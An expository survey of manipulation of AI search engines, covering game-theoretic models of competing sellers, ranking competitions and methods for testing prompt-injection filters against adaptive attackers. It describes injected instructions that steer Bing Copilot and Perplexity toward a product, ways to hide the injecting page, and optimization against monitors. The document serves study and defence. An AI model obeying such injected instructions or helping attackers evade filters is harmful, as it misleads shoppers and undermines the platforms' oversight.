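The top K places are safe if the document in place K leads the next one by more than the largest o among the documents below it. Suppose a blender listing has 20 replaceable words, each with an overlap of 99%. Then o = 1 − 0.99^20, or about 0.18. With 100 such words, o would be about 0.63, so the certificate is much harder to obtain for long texts.

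The researchers tested several ranking models and could certify them less often than earlier work had certified text classifiers. The averaging also made the ranking worse. On one set of web documents, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.443 to 0.364. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so it is 1 if that result always comes first and 0.5 if always second. Estimating the scores took 1,000 altered copies of a document.

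The certificate covers only synonym swaps, which are a small part of what a blender seller can do. It does not cover added text, such as invented reviews or injected instructions. Its limit applies to changes within existing documents, so it does not protect against a manipulator who publishes new ones.

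## What happens when many publishers compete and the engine changes its rules?

The guarantees in the previous section limit what one manipulator can do to one answer. In a real market, a blender maker who manipulates an AI search engine takes sales from rivals, who may copy the trick. The engine may then change how it ranks pages. Researchers study these reactions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They also run competitions in which people or language models rewrite documents round after round to rank higher.

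### When several sellers attack at once

Nestaas and colleagues wrote pages for four invented, competing products and asked two working engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity (running Claude 3 Opus), for a recommendation. They varied how many of the four pages carried an injected instruction. A seller did better by attacking, however many rivals were doing the same. But when more sellers attacked, the engines recommended every product less often than when nobody did. Claude often refused to recommend anything after reading several injections.

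This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. The table applies the standard textbook payoffs to two blender makers, and each cell gives the first maker's payoff.

| | Rival abstains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First maker abstains | 3 | 0 |
| First maker attacks | 5 | 1 |

Attacking is better in both columns, so both makers attack and get 1 each instead of 3.

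The sellers' shared loss in this experiment arose because the engines recommended less when given conflicting instructions. If an engine always ranked all four products, one seller's lost place would be another's gain. If every seller attacked, they would then lose only their effort as a group, unless shoppers stopped using the engine.

The set-up may also have made the dilemma more severe. The engines were told to look only at pages on the researchers' own website, so an engine that distrusted all four sellers had no other source to use. In a related test, Claude chose between plugins that fetch news, one neutral and the others tied to a single broadcaster. One attacking plugin could displace the neutral one, but when several attacked, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or used none. If a search engine similarly responded to suspicious blender pages by citing a magazine test, honest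 sources would be better off and attackers would gain less.

### Restraint between repeat rivals

Sellers who expect to meet again have a reason to hold back, because an attack today may bring retaliation tomorrow. Suppose each maker abstains as long as the other does, but attacks forever after the first attack. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Let T be the payoff from attacking a rival who abstains (5 in the table), R the payoff when both abstain (3), and P the payoff when both attack (1). A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Abstaining forever is then worth

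R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

An attack brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ)

Abstaining is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Restraint can last if both makers value the next round at least half as much as the current one.

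Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each maker expects the other to attack in every round, each does best by attacking too, however patient it is.

### Hu's model of ranking attacks

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, applied this reasoning to two publishers who sell interchangeable products and share a market worth 1 in each round. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, that publisher takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers get worse and users lose trust, so the publishers split a market worth only β, which is less than 1. The payoffs are

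R = 1/2
T = 1/2 + p/2 − c
P = 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c

and a publisher who abstains while the other attacks gets (1 − p)/2. Putting these into the standard condition gives

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

A higher attack cost lowers this threshold and makes restraint easier, while a higher β raises it because a general attack then does less damage and is less of a threat.

The effect of p is less obvious, because a defence that makes attacks fail more often can turn abstaining publishers into attackers. For c = 0.05, β = 0.4 and δ = 0.6, the table compares what a publisher gains in the first round of an attack with its discounted losses from all later rounds, when both publishers attack.

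| Success rate | Gain in first round | Later losses | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.44 | abstain |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 | attack |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.12 | abstain |

Cutting the success rate from 90% to 60% reduces the chance of taking the rival's half of the market by a third, but it reduces the chance that both attacks succeed by more than half, from 81% to 36%. The defence therefore reduces the threat of mutual damage more than the incentive to attack. At 30%, the expected gain is smaller than the cost of attacking. In this example, attacking is worthwhile only when the success rate is between about 38% and 73%.

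The algebra is correct, but the reversal affects few publishers. A publisher would attack if its patience, δ, is below a threshold, which is 0.577 when the success rate is 90% and 0.613 when it is 60%. Only publishers with δ between those two values would behave differently, abstaining at 90% and attacking at 60%.

The reversal also depends on how publishers punish one another. Hu considers a milder strategy, tit-for-tat, in which a publisher answers one attack with one attack and then stops. The two never attack in the same round, so β drops out and the condition becomes

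δ ≥ 1 − 2c/p

With the same fixed cost, the threshold falls from 0.89 to 0.83 to 0.67 as the success rate drops from 90% to 60% to 30%, so a better defence always helps. If the cost rises with the square of the success rate, a better defence makes restraint harder under tit-for-tat. Nobody has measured how real publishers retaliate or how their costs rise, so the model can't predict whether a given defence would make them more or less restrained.

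Hu also argues that limiting the highest success rate an attacker can reach may be futile. In the example above, the most profitable rate is about 56%, so lowering the limit from 90% to 60% would not reduce the attacker's best payoff. But this assumes that an attacker who chooses a rate also sets the rate at which the rival will retaliate. Under Hu's own payoffs for publishers with different success rates, each publisher always earns more by raising its own rate if the cost is fixed. Such an attacker would go up to the limit, so lowering it would hurt the attacker. The limit would be futile only if the cost of an attack rose steeply with its success rate.

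The warning about cheap attacks is more relevant to AI search, because a language model can rewrite a listing for very little. If attacking costs nothing, the threshold for δ is 1/(1 + (1 − β)p), which approaches 1 as the success rate approaches zero. At a success rate of 5%, a publisher would need a δ of at least 0.97 to abstain. A weak attack may therefore be worth trying even when it seldom works, although it also does less harm.

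A one-off cost deters less than a recurring one. If a publisher pays the 0.05 only for the first attack, the threshold at a success rate of 90% rises from 0.577 to 0.622. An engine that makes publishers redo their work, for example by regularly changing its filters, would therefore deter them more than one that is hard to break the first time but never changes.

To suggest realistic values, Hu takes success rates from published experiments and computing costs of $15 to $450 from Pfrommer and colleagues. Dividing those costs by a profit of $1,000 to $100,000 per round gives values of c from 0.00015 to 0.45. An attack is practically free at the low end of this range, while at the high end publishers have no incentive to attack even with a 90% success rate. The success rates are also hard to apply to the model, because the experiments counted a recommendation or a better rank as a success, while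 in the model success means taking the entire market.

### Rivals who are weak, hidden or numerous

The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can retaliate effectively. Suppose one blender maker's attacks succeed 90% of the time and the other's only 30%, with the same cost and β as before. The stronger maker would abstain only if δ were at least 1.73, which is impossible because δ cannot exceed 1. It earns about 0.67 per round when both attack, compared with 0.5 when neither does. A small honest shop that won't manipulate at all is in an even weaker position because it can't threaten to retaliate.

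To retaliate, the victim also has to know who attacked. Hu assumes that each publisher sees what the other did in every round, but notes that real publishers see only rankings, citations and traffic. Nestaas and colleagues showed how an attacker could stay hidden by placing an instruction on one page that told the engine to cite only a particular invented newspaper, whose own page contained no such instruction. This worked on Bing in at most 25% of trials, but in 80% of the successes Bing did not mention the page that contained the instruction. The newspaper's rivals would have seen their citations disappear without knowing why. Citations can also disappear through ordinary variation between answers, so a publisher who retaliates after every bad week will sometimes do so when nobody has attacked. Waiting for proof avoids this mistake but lets attackers profit in the meantime.

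More competitors make restraint harder to sustain. With ten equal sellers, each has a tenth of the sales, so even the harshest retaliation can take away only 0.1 per round. If an attack costs 0.05 and has a 60% chance of capturing the whole market, the expected first-round gain is 0.49, and restraint requires a δ of at least 0.83. With two equal sellers, the same attack gains 0.25 and retaliation can take away at most 0.5 per round, so a δ of one third could be enough.

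Hu concludes instead that restraint becomes easier once a market has many attackers. That result is unreliable because the payoff formula gives every attacker a share whenever any attack succeeds, even those whose own attack failed. The shares can therefore add up to more than the whole market.

### Copying the winner

Ranking competitions show how people behave when they can see a ranking but not the rule that produces it. Each player receives a query and a starting document, edits the document, sees the new ranking and the other players' documents, and edits again. Nearly all of this research concerns legitimate edits that are not supposed to lower a document's quality, so it is better evidence of how publishers learn from one another than of how they use prompt injection or invented reviews.

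Raifer and colleagues ran the first of these competitions with students in 2017. The students tended to copy features of documents that had recently ranked first, according to Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) in *CSP*. Copying makes sense because past winners are the only available evidence about the hidden rule. Raifer and colleagues also showed mathematically that this strategy can lead to an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

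Student competitions are slow, and researchers need a new one for each question, so Mordo and colleagues built a simulator in which language models take the place of the student authors. They ran competitions for 30 commercial queries, each with four or five players and 30 rounds. The players in each competition used the same small model, such as Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2, but had different personas, such as a student or a professional editor. The researchers compared these competitions with an earlier one in which groups of four students competed on 15 queries for seven rounds.

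In both kinds of competition, winning documents became more alike from round to round, and so did the top two documents in each ranking. The models' documents were more similar than the students', and some players copied a rival's text outright. With Gemma, only about half of the five documents in a ranking were still distinct by the end. Instructions that forbade copying kept more documents distinct, but readers rated those documents slightly lower for quality and relevance. An engine that penalized all imitation might therefore also discourage weaker publishers from adopting what good pages do well.

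The most successful student in each group won 2.62 times as often as the average player, compared with 1.4 times for the models. Mordo and colleagues suggest that this may be because the students differed in motivation and the models were similar to each other. Some of the gap comes from the different lengths of the games. If four equal players won independently at random, the luckiest would win, on average, about 1.8 times as often as the average player over the students' seven rounds and about 1.4 times as often over the models' 30. The students' figure is therefore well above chance, while the models' figure is about what luck alone would produce.

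The researchers also repeated the simulations with three ranking methods, one based on matching words and two on comparing meanings. The ranking method had little effect on how quickly documents converged, while the language model had a much larger effect. But each competition used one ranking method throughout, so the players never had to adapt to a rule change.

### Training an agent to win

In those simulations, the models saw past rankings in their prompts but did not learn from them permanently. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained models before the competition began, using rankings as the only feedback. Each training example took the highest- and lowest-ranked of several documents and made the model more likely to write documents like the first and less likely to write documents like the second.

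The researchers compared two ways of producing the examples. In the static version, a model rewrote one document five times for each of 450 queries, with no opponents. In the dynamic version, five copies of the model competed for 30 rounds on each query. Each trained agent then played 50 new games against four untrained agents based on various models. An agent with no advantage would win about 20% of rounds.

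| Trained agent | Training | Trained agent's wins | Best opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | static | 29% | 20% |
| Mistral | dynamic | 60% | 11% |
| Gemma | dynamic | 34% | 19% |
| Qwen | dynamic | 33% | 18% |
| Llama | dynamic | 24% | 24% |

Mordo and colleagues attribute Mistral's jump from 29% to 60% to practice against opponents who adapt. However, their published procedure adds one example per query in the static version and one per round in the dynamic version, so the static version has 450 training examples and the dynamic version has 13,500. The extra training may explain much of the difference. Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training, so a publisher could apparently gain more from training than from choosing a better model. Llama's result shows that the method doesn't always work.

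These experiments also come closest to testing what happens when an engine changes its rule. The researchers trained Mistral with one ranking method and tested it with others:

| Trained on | Tested on | Trained agent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | E5 | 60% |
| E5 | E5, a version trained on labelled examples | 27% |
| E5 | Contriever | 28% |
| E5 | BM25 | 29% |
| Contriever | E5 | 50% |
| Contriever | E5, a version trained on labelled examples | 44% |
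| Contriever | BM25 | 58% |

An agent trained on E5 lost about four fifths of its advantage over the 20% win rate expected by chance when the ranking rule changed, but one trained on Contriever still won at least 44% of rounds under every other rule. An engine therefore can't assume that a new ranking method will force manipulators to start again. Some of what they learned under the old rule may apply to ranking systems in general.

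The agents were also supposed to preserve the original document's content. During the first four rounds, more than half of the sentences in their edited versions followed from the original, and the trained agent usually stayed closer to it than the untrained ones. But many sentences could still have lacked support in the original, and the researchers did not check whether the additions were true. Calling these edits legitimate therefore relies partly on the instructions the agents received.

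### Does the competition settle down?

If every publisher copies the top-ranked page, their pages may eventually stop changing, but users then get several versions of the same page. Engines can counter this by diversifying their results, which means ranking a page lower if it adds little to those above it. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) worked out whether publishers facing such a rule ever reach an equilibrium.

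Suppose some shoppers want a quiet blender and others want a powerful one. The model places these needs at 0 and 1 on a line, and a publisher can write a page anywhere between them. A page's relevance to a shopper falls with the square of its distance from what the shopper wants. The publisher's payoff is the value the page adds for users at its place in the ranking. Reinman and colleagues compared two existing ranking rules. xQuAD favours pages that serve needs the higher-ranked pages leave unmet, while xMMR favours pages that differ from those already ranked.

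| Rule | Situation | Does an equilibrium exist? | Are the pages different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xQuAD | needs spread evenly around the average | yes, exactly one | no, all identical |
| xQuAD | lopsided needs, three or more publishers | not always | – |
| xMMR | two publishers | yes | yes |
| xMMR | three or more publishers | not always | yes, if there is one |

If half the shoppers want a quiet blender and half want a powerful one, xQuAD, a rule the engine adopted to get variety, leads every publisher to write the same page, halfway between the two. If three quarters want a quiet blender, the rest want a powerful one, and there are three publishers, no equilibrium exists. Whatever the three have written, at least one can gain by rewriting, which gives another a reason to rewrite, so the pages keep changing.

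Reinman and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to rank pages by the same quantity that determines the publishers' payoffs. They prove that an equilibrium then always exists and can be found one publisher at a time. In the lopsided example, under this version of xQuAD, the first publisher writes at 0.25, the average of what shoppers want. The need this leaves unmet is 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.047 for quiet blenders and 0.25 × 0.75² ≈ 0.141 for powerful ones. The second publisher writes at the average weighted by those needs:

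0.141 / (0.047 + 0.141) = 0.75

Repeating the calculation puts the third publisher back at 0.25. The pages stop changing, and shoppers who want power get a page that suits them better. But when needs are evenly spread, this version of xQuAD still gives identical pages.

The proof depends on the assumption that a publisher's payoff equals the value users get from its page, which isn't true for manipulators. The maker of a mediocre blender profits from a recommendation even if the shopper regrets it, so the engine can't align its rule with that seller's interests by measuring relevance better. The model also assumes that publishers know the ranking rule and compete for one query.

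The last assumption matters because AI search engines turn one question into several searches, a process called query fan-out. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) reports earlier findings that competition can lose its equilibrium as the number of query variations grows. With fan-out, publishers may therefore keep changing their pages even under a rule that would be stable for a single query.

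### When the engine moves first

In the models so far, the engine's rule is fixed and the publishers play against one another. An engine can also choose its rule with their reactions in mind. Economists call this a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a choice, and the followers see it and respond. Hardt and colleagues (2016) studied a version of it in *Strategic Classification*, where the leader sets a rule for accepting or rejecting people and each applicant then alters their features if the benefit exceeds the cost. For a rule f, an applicant with features x moves to the features y that maximize

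f(y) − cost of changing x into y

where f(y) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The leader looks for the rule that gives the most accurate decisions after everyone has moved.

Suppose an engine scores blender pages by how much test data they contain, and only products whose pages honestly score 6 or more deserve a recommendation. A recommendation is worth $100 to the publisher, and raising a score by one point costs $25. If the engine recommends every page that scores at least 6, any publisher whose page honestly scores 2 or more will buy the missing points. If the engine allows for this by raising the threshold to 10, a publisher with an honest score of 6 can just afford the four extra points, but one with a score of 5 would have to spend $125 and won't, so the engine recommends the right products.

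Honest sellers pay for this accuracy. One with a score of 7 spends $75 on edits that tell shoppers nothing new, and one who refuses to make such edits loses the recommendation. The solution also fails if manipulators have lower costs, because at $10 a point, a seller with a score of zero can reach 10 for $100. The engine would have to reward something that costs more for bad products than for good ones, much as classical search engines moved from rewarding repeated keywords to rewarding links from trusted sites.

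An engine that reacts only to the last round of manipulation may end up in a cycle. Suppose it can rely on either customer reviews or test statistics, and manipulators can fake only one of them. When the engine relies on reviews, manipulators fake reviews. When it switches to statistics, they fake those instead, and the engine switches back. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, but there is one in which both sides choose at random. If the engine picks either signal with equal probability for each query, manipulators succeed half the time whichever they fake. If manipulators are also equally likely to fake either signal, neither side gains by changing its odds.

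This randomness would make answers less consistent for users, so an engine would use a better option if it had one. Checking reviews and statistics together, for example, would force manipulators to fake both. A contest therefore cycles or settles depending on whether the engine can keep adding signals that are hard to fake. The two-sided simulation by Wang and colleagues ran for only three rounds, too few to show whether the contest had settled or was cycling slowly.

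Stackelberg models also assume that publishers know the engine's rule and that the engine knows publishers' costs. In practice, Google discloses little about its rule, and publishers learn slowly from answers that vary. The engine might therefore change the rule again before publishers have worked out the last change. That would make manipulation harder, but it would also prevent honest publishers from learning what the engine rewards. In these models, the engine's commitment to a rule is supposed to improve honest publishers' pages through that learning.

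Repeated-game models depend on publishers keeping the same identity, because retaliation and lost reputation matter little to someone who can start again under another name. For a manipulator with many accounts, like the promotional network that Tang and colleagues traced, δ applies to each account separately and may be close to zero, even if the company behind the accounts plans years ahead.

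## How should a defence be tested against an adaptive opponent?

Suppose a shopping platform has built a filter against manipulated listings. For each query, its AI search engine retrieves ten listings, the filter moves suspicious ones to the bottom, and a language model ranks the rest and recommends three. Before relying on the filter, the platform wants to know how much a seller could still gain by adapting to it.

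Carlini and colleagues wrote the usual procedure for such a test in 2019, for image classifiers. Researchers have since adapted it to prompt injection, but the developers of the ranking filters described earlier followed only parts of it.

### Setting the rules

The platform starts with a threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could alter the model's weights. In Shen and colleagues' threat model for AI search, the attacker wants a particular output, such as a mention of their own product, and can replace a few of the retrieved documents with any text, but can't break into the search company's machines.

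To test its defence against the blender seller, the platform might let the attacker change one listing, make 100 submissions, and use unlimited computing on their own machine. The attack succeeds if the blender reaches the top three and the filter does not flag it. A promotional network with many accounts needs its own threat model and test.

It also helps to decide in advance what each result would mean. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for monitors that check an AI agent's actions from outside the model. If attacks optimized against the monitors hardly ever succeed, the monitors are better than earlier defences. If the monitors fail, their previous good scores did not measure security. The platform might decide not to use its filter if more than 10% of sellers can beat it within 100 submissions. If it chose the figure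 after seeing the results, it could pick one that the filter meets.

### What the attacker may know

The testers should get a working copy of the filter, its instructions and its threshold. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Sellers may learn about the filter from a former employee, or by comparing listings that passed with listings that did not.

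Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to rely on a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A fresh random product order for each query meets both conditions. A secret list of banned phrases is easy to replace, but a seller can discover it by removing one phrase at a time from a demoted listing.

Keeping the whole filter secret slows attackers down. The attack on MELON, for example, succeeded less often when the attacker did not know the defence. But outsiders cannot check a secret filter, and the platform cannot know how long the secret will last. The platform could test the filter both with and without giving the attacker the details, and treat any extra protection from secrecy as lasting only until the details leak. It could also let outside researchers examine the filter under a confidentiality agreement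 and publish their results without the threshold. Such access could save the researchers time. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the nine image-classifier defences they tested as attacking them.

### Attacking the whole engine

A program that attacks only the filter may produce listings that pass but rank badly. One that attacks only the ranker may produce listings that rank well but get caught. The testers should therefore optimize against both at once, for example by maximizing

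average over product orders of (places gained if the listing passes the filter, 0 if it does not)

Nimase and colleagues report a similar measure, the share of products that an edit moves into first place without the language-model judge flagging it. Content Improvement moved 22% of products into first place, and 21% of all products both reached first place and passed the judge. Added quotations moved 15% into first place, but only 3% also passed. An optimizer rewarded for both ranking first and passing the judge would soon stop adding quotations. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) applies a comparable rule to web-browsing agents, counting an attack only if the agent takes the harmful action before the defence raises its first alarm.

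If the engine retrieves listings by matching words, the test must include that stage too.

The attack program also needs a measure of how close each attempt came. If it is told only whether an attempt succeeded, it can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and its search becomes close to random. Nasr and colleagues had a second model score each attempt from 1 to 10, and gave the program that score along with the target system's output. The platform can give its testers the filter's suspicion score for the same reason. A real seller would not see this score but might approximate it with a home-made copy of the filter.

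### Success against budget

A single success rate hides how much effort the attacker needed. A better result is a curve:

S(k) = share of targets on which the attacker succeeds at least once within k attempts

Here are invented results for two filters.

| Submissions allowed | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 10 | 15% | 12% |
| 100 | 55% | 18% |

Filter A is better against sellers who try once, but filter B is much better against persistent ones. A report that gave only the rate for one submission would lead the platform to choose A.

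When an attack's success rate levels off, the remaining targets are not necessarily safe. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, yet people succeeded in scenarios where it had failed, so the defence still had weaknesses that the search had not found.

The budget should cover several kinds of resource. Athalye and colleagues write that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Submissions to the platform are different, because the platform can count them, charge for them, and ban sellers who make too many. The report should therefore list the number of submissions separately from the amount of private computing.

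### Human testers

People still find attacks that programs miss, so the platform should hire human testers, preferably people who write product listings for a living. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system, although participants in their competition did not know whether a defence was present.

That competition also shows that the share of human testers' submissions that succeed can be a misleading measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting, which marks off the text that the model should trust. With the detector PromptGuard, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The defences probably did not help the attackers. The contest awarded more points for shorter injections, so people who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. Different people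 may also have attempted the defended and undefended tasks.

A test would be more informative if every tester had the same number of attempts on each listing and the researchers recorded when each tester first succeeded. They should report both how many testers succeeded and whether any did. The second matters more for a platform that faces thousands of sellers, who may share what they learn.

### The cost to honest sellers

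A filter that demotes every listing would stop every attack, so the platform has to set the false-positive rate before the attacks begin, using honest listings that played no part in developing the filter. Some of these listings should have been polished by a professional or a language model, since a filter may flag good writing as manipulation. The platform should also check each product category separately, because Nimase and colleagues found that a threshold that suits one catalogue can flag far too many honest listings in another.

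With the rate fixed, the platform can compare the manipulators' remaining gain with the harm to honest sellers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 listings are manipulated, and each gains two places on average without the filter. With the filter running, they gain 0.3 places using fixed attacks but 1.2 using adaptive ones. Against adaptive sellers, the filter therefore saves their rivals 50 × 0.8 = 40 places in total, although a test using only fixed attacks would suggest 85. If the filter also wrongly demotes 2% of the 950 honest listings by five places each, those 19 sellers lose 95 places in total. Other listings move up as a result, but only because of the filter's mistakes.

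Besides producing false positives, a defence can make the service slower or less useful. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* therefore measures the extra processing, how useful the system remains, and how often the defence interrupts to request approval. On a shopping platform, the nearest equivalent to an approval request is a listing that staff have to review.

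### Testing again after every change

The test applies to one version of the filter and one version of the engine. A new ranking model may respond to different wording, and retraining a defence can create a weakness elsewhere. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, cites a case from Anthropic. Training taught Claude to recognize injected instructions in tool output, but early versions then became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text a user had pasted in.

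After each change, the platform should replay its stored attacks to check that no old weakness has returned. It also has to search for new attacks, because the stored ones were optimized against an earlier version. Using the same lists and product orders before and after the change makes the comparison more precise.

### When an attack fails

An attack can fail because the filter is good or because the attack is bad. Carlini and colleagues propose several ways of telling the difference, which apply to the blender filter as follows:

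- Double the number of attempts. If more attacks succeed, the search stopped too early.
- Remove the limits on the edit. A seller who may replace the whole listing, invent specifications and copy the winning product should nearly always be able to reach the top three. If the program still fails, it probably has a fault.
- Attack a filter that is bad on purpose, such as one that flags only the word "best". A program that cannot beat this one will not reveal much about a better one.
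- Compare the program with random edits. If random edits succeed on listings where the program fails, the program needs work.
- If the engine uses randomness, fix it at one value and make the attack work there first. Then restore the randomness and see how far the success rate falls.

They warn against treating such checks as a complete list. A useless defence could pass all of them.

An attack program can also fail because it keeps trying variations of one idea. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test by Google in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one technique, faking turns in the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique, so it had evidently not explored it thoroughly.

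Damianakis and Psounis propose reporting coverage, the share of known techniques that succeed at least once. Their program, AutoPI, uses a published classification that groups 132 variants of prompt injection into 34 techniques. It writes an injection for each variant and revises those that fail. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI succeeded at least once with over 90% of the techniques, compared with at most 65% for the other attackers tested. But at equal cost, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in more scenarios than AutoPI, so a high success rate can come from a narrow set of attacks.

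Coverage depends on the classification, and AutoPI has an advantage because it takes its attacks from the same classification used to score it. Damianakis and Psounis address this by labelling every attacker's successful texts in the same way and by comparing the texts with a measure that does not use the classification. For the blender filter, the platform would need a different list, with entries such as invented reviews, selective comparisons and appeals to authority. The test would not cover any technique left off that list.

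### What no successes can prove

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance p of success, all n attempts would fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which this probability is still at least 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. That sounds safe, but a seller with a 1% chance per attempt has a

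1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To bring the upper bound for 100 attempts down to 5%, the testers would need about 5,840 failures and no successes. In general, they need roughly 58 times as many attempts as the seller will make.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against a program that revised its attack strategies over hundreds of rounds to get models to reveal secrets placed in their prompts. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output filter, which used ordinary code to check each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the upper bound on the leak rate would be about 0.02% per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak over 5,000 attempts would still be 63%.

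But the attacks were not independent, since the program built new ones from old ones. The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, so it doesn't cover techniques the program never tried. The filter's design is a better reason for confidence in it, because the developers know which secrets must not appear and can write code to look for them. A shopping platform has no such list of forbidden outputs, because the same sentence can be true of one blender and false of another.

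### Whole lists, not single listings

The results of a test on 100 listings from ten lists are not independent, because the ten listings in each list share the same query, rivals and original ranking. If one listing is too strong to displace, the other nine cannot reach first place. If the filter is lenient towards the list's category, it will be lenient towards all ten.

In an extreme case, an attack works on every listing in five lists and on none in the other five, for a success rate of 50%. Treating the 100 listings as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 60%. But the test has only ten independent observations, one per list, which give an interval of 20% to 80%.

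To avoid this mistake, Nimase and colleagues resample whole lists. They draw lists at random, with replacement, from each of the five datasets in *GEO-Bench*, taking as many as the dataset contains, so some lists appear more than once and others not at all. They keep every target in the drawn lists and recalculate the average. After 5,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. The guided search's gain of 0.179, for instance, has an interval of 0.157 to 0.200. One dataset contains only three lists and another only four, and Nimase and colleagues warn that the intervals for these two are coarse.

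A common approximation shows how much information is lost. If m is the number of targets in each list and ρ is the correlation between targets in the same list, then

effective number of targets = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The benchmark has 729 targets, about 8.8 per list. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 within each list, they provide about as much information as 219 independent targets. Adding new lists is better than adding more targets from existing lists.

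Resampling fails when there are no successes, because every resample also contains none and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Testers have to use the zero-success bound instead, counting each list as one trial. If the 300 failed attempts consisted of 30 on each of ten lists, and attempts on the same list always had the same outcome, they would amount to ten trials and the upper bound would be 26% rather than 1%.

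### Comparing two filters

To compare two filters, a platform has to run the same attacks on both, optimizing each attack afresh for each filter. If one filter's developers report that tree search beat it on 10% of listings, and another's report that persuasive rewriting beat theirs on 20%, the figures don't show which filter is better. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* follows this rule by refining attacks from scratch for each defence. In a separate test, the attacker can't query the target agent and reuses pages optimized against another.

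Even then, averages for each attack can mislead. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 listings under filter A, but on different listings, so 40 are vulnerable. Under filter B, both succeed on the same 30. Filter A scores better against each attack, but filter B is better against a seller who can choose between them for each listing. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing defences by the best attack on each target.

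The attackers also need comparable resources. Damianakis and Psounis found that one attempt by AutoPI used 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor time, while attempts by three other programs used between 2.9 and 14.5 seconds, including the time spent training them. They therefore gave each program the same total computing time and let the number of attempts vary. The ranking of defences can also depend on the measure used. In another study they cite, the detector PIGuard lowered the overall attack success rate most, but MELON eliminated 18.8% of the distinct weaknesses, compared with PIGuard's 12.5%.

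With many comparisons, some differences will appear by chance. Nimase and colleagues compared 276 pairs of attack methods. At the usual 5% significance level, about 14 pairs would have seemed to differ even if all the methods had been equally good. After a correction for this, 160 pairs still differed.

### Publishing the attacks

Once testers publish their strongest attack, other developers can train on it and report that their filters stop it. The attack then becomes part of the next fixed test. Training on known attacks can even make a defence worse against unfamiliar ones. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added automatically generated attacks, most of them based on two templates, to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

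Testing a defence on attacks kept out of its training helps for a while. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reserved five families of injection for testing its defence, RETA. But all five were already public, so the next developer could train on them. A platform could keep a private set of attacks and replace it regularly, although outsiders would have to trust the platform's account of the results.

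Publishing the search program is better than publishing its output, because the program can produce new attacks for each new defence. It can still become a fixed test if developers run it unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no single strategy would have broken all 13 of the defences they examined, and that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". The programs of 2025 and 2026 have weakened the claim about automation, but developers still have to work out what their own defence relies on and attack that.

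Publication also helps manipulators. Nasr and colleagues concede this, but argue that secrecy would be more dangerous because people would keep deploying defences that only seem robust. Nimase and colleagues released their code and texts but restricted their use and left out instructions for targeting live services.

### Testing on live engines

An offline copy of the engine gives repeatable results. RETA has its models always choose the most probable next word, so each model gives the same answer to the same input every time. This makes defences easier to compare, but shoppers use engines whose answers vary, so a seller may fail on one run and succeed on another.

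A test on a live engine has to allow for differences between queries as well as between runs. If the testers use Q queries and ask each one R times, the variance of the average success rate is

variance between queries / Q + variance between runs / (Q × R)

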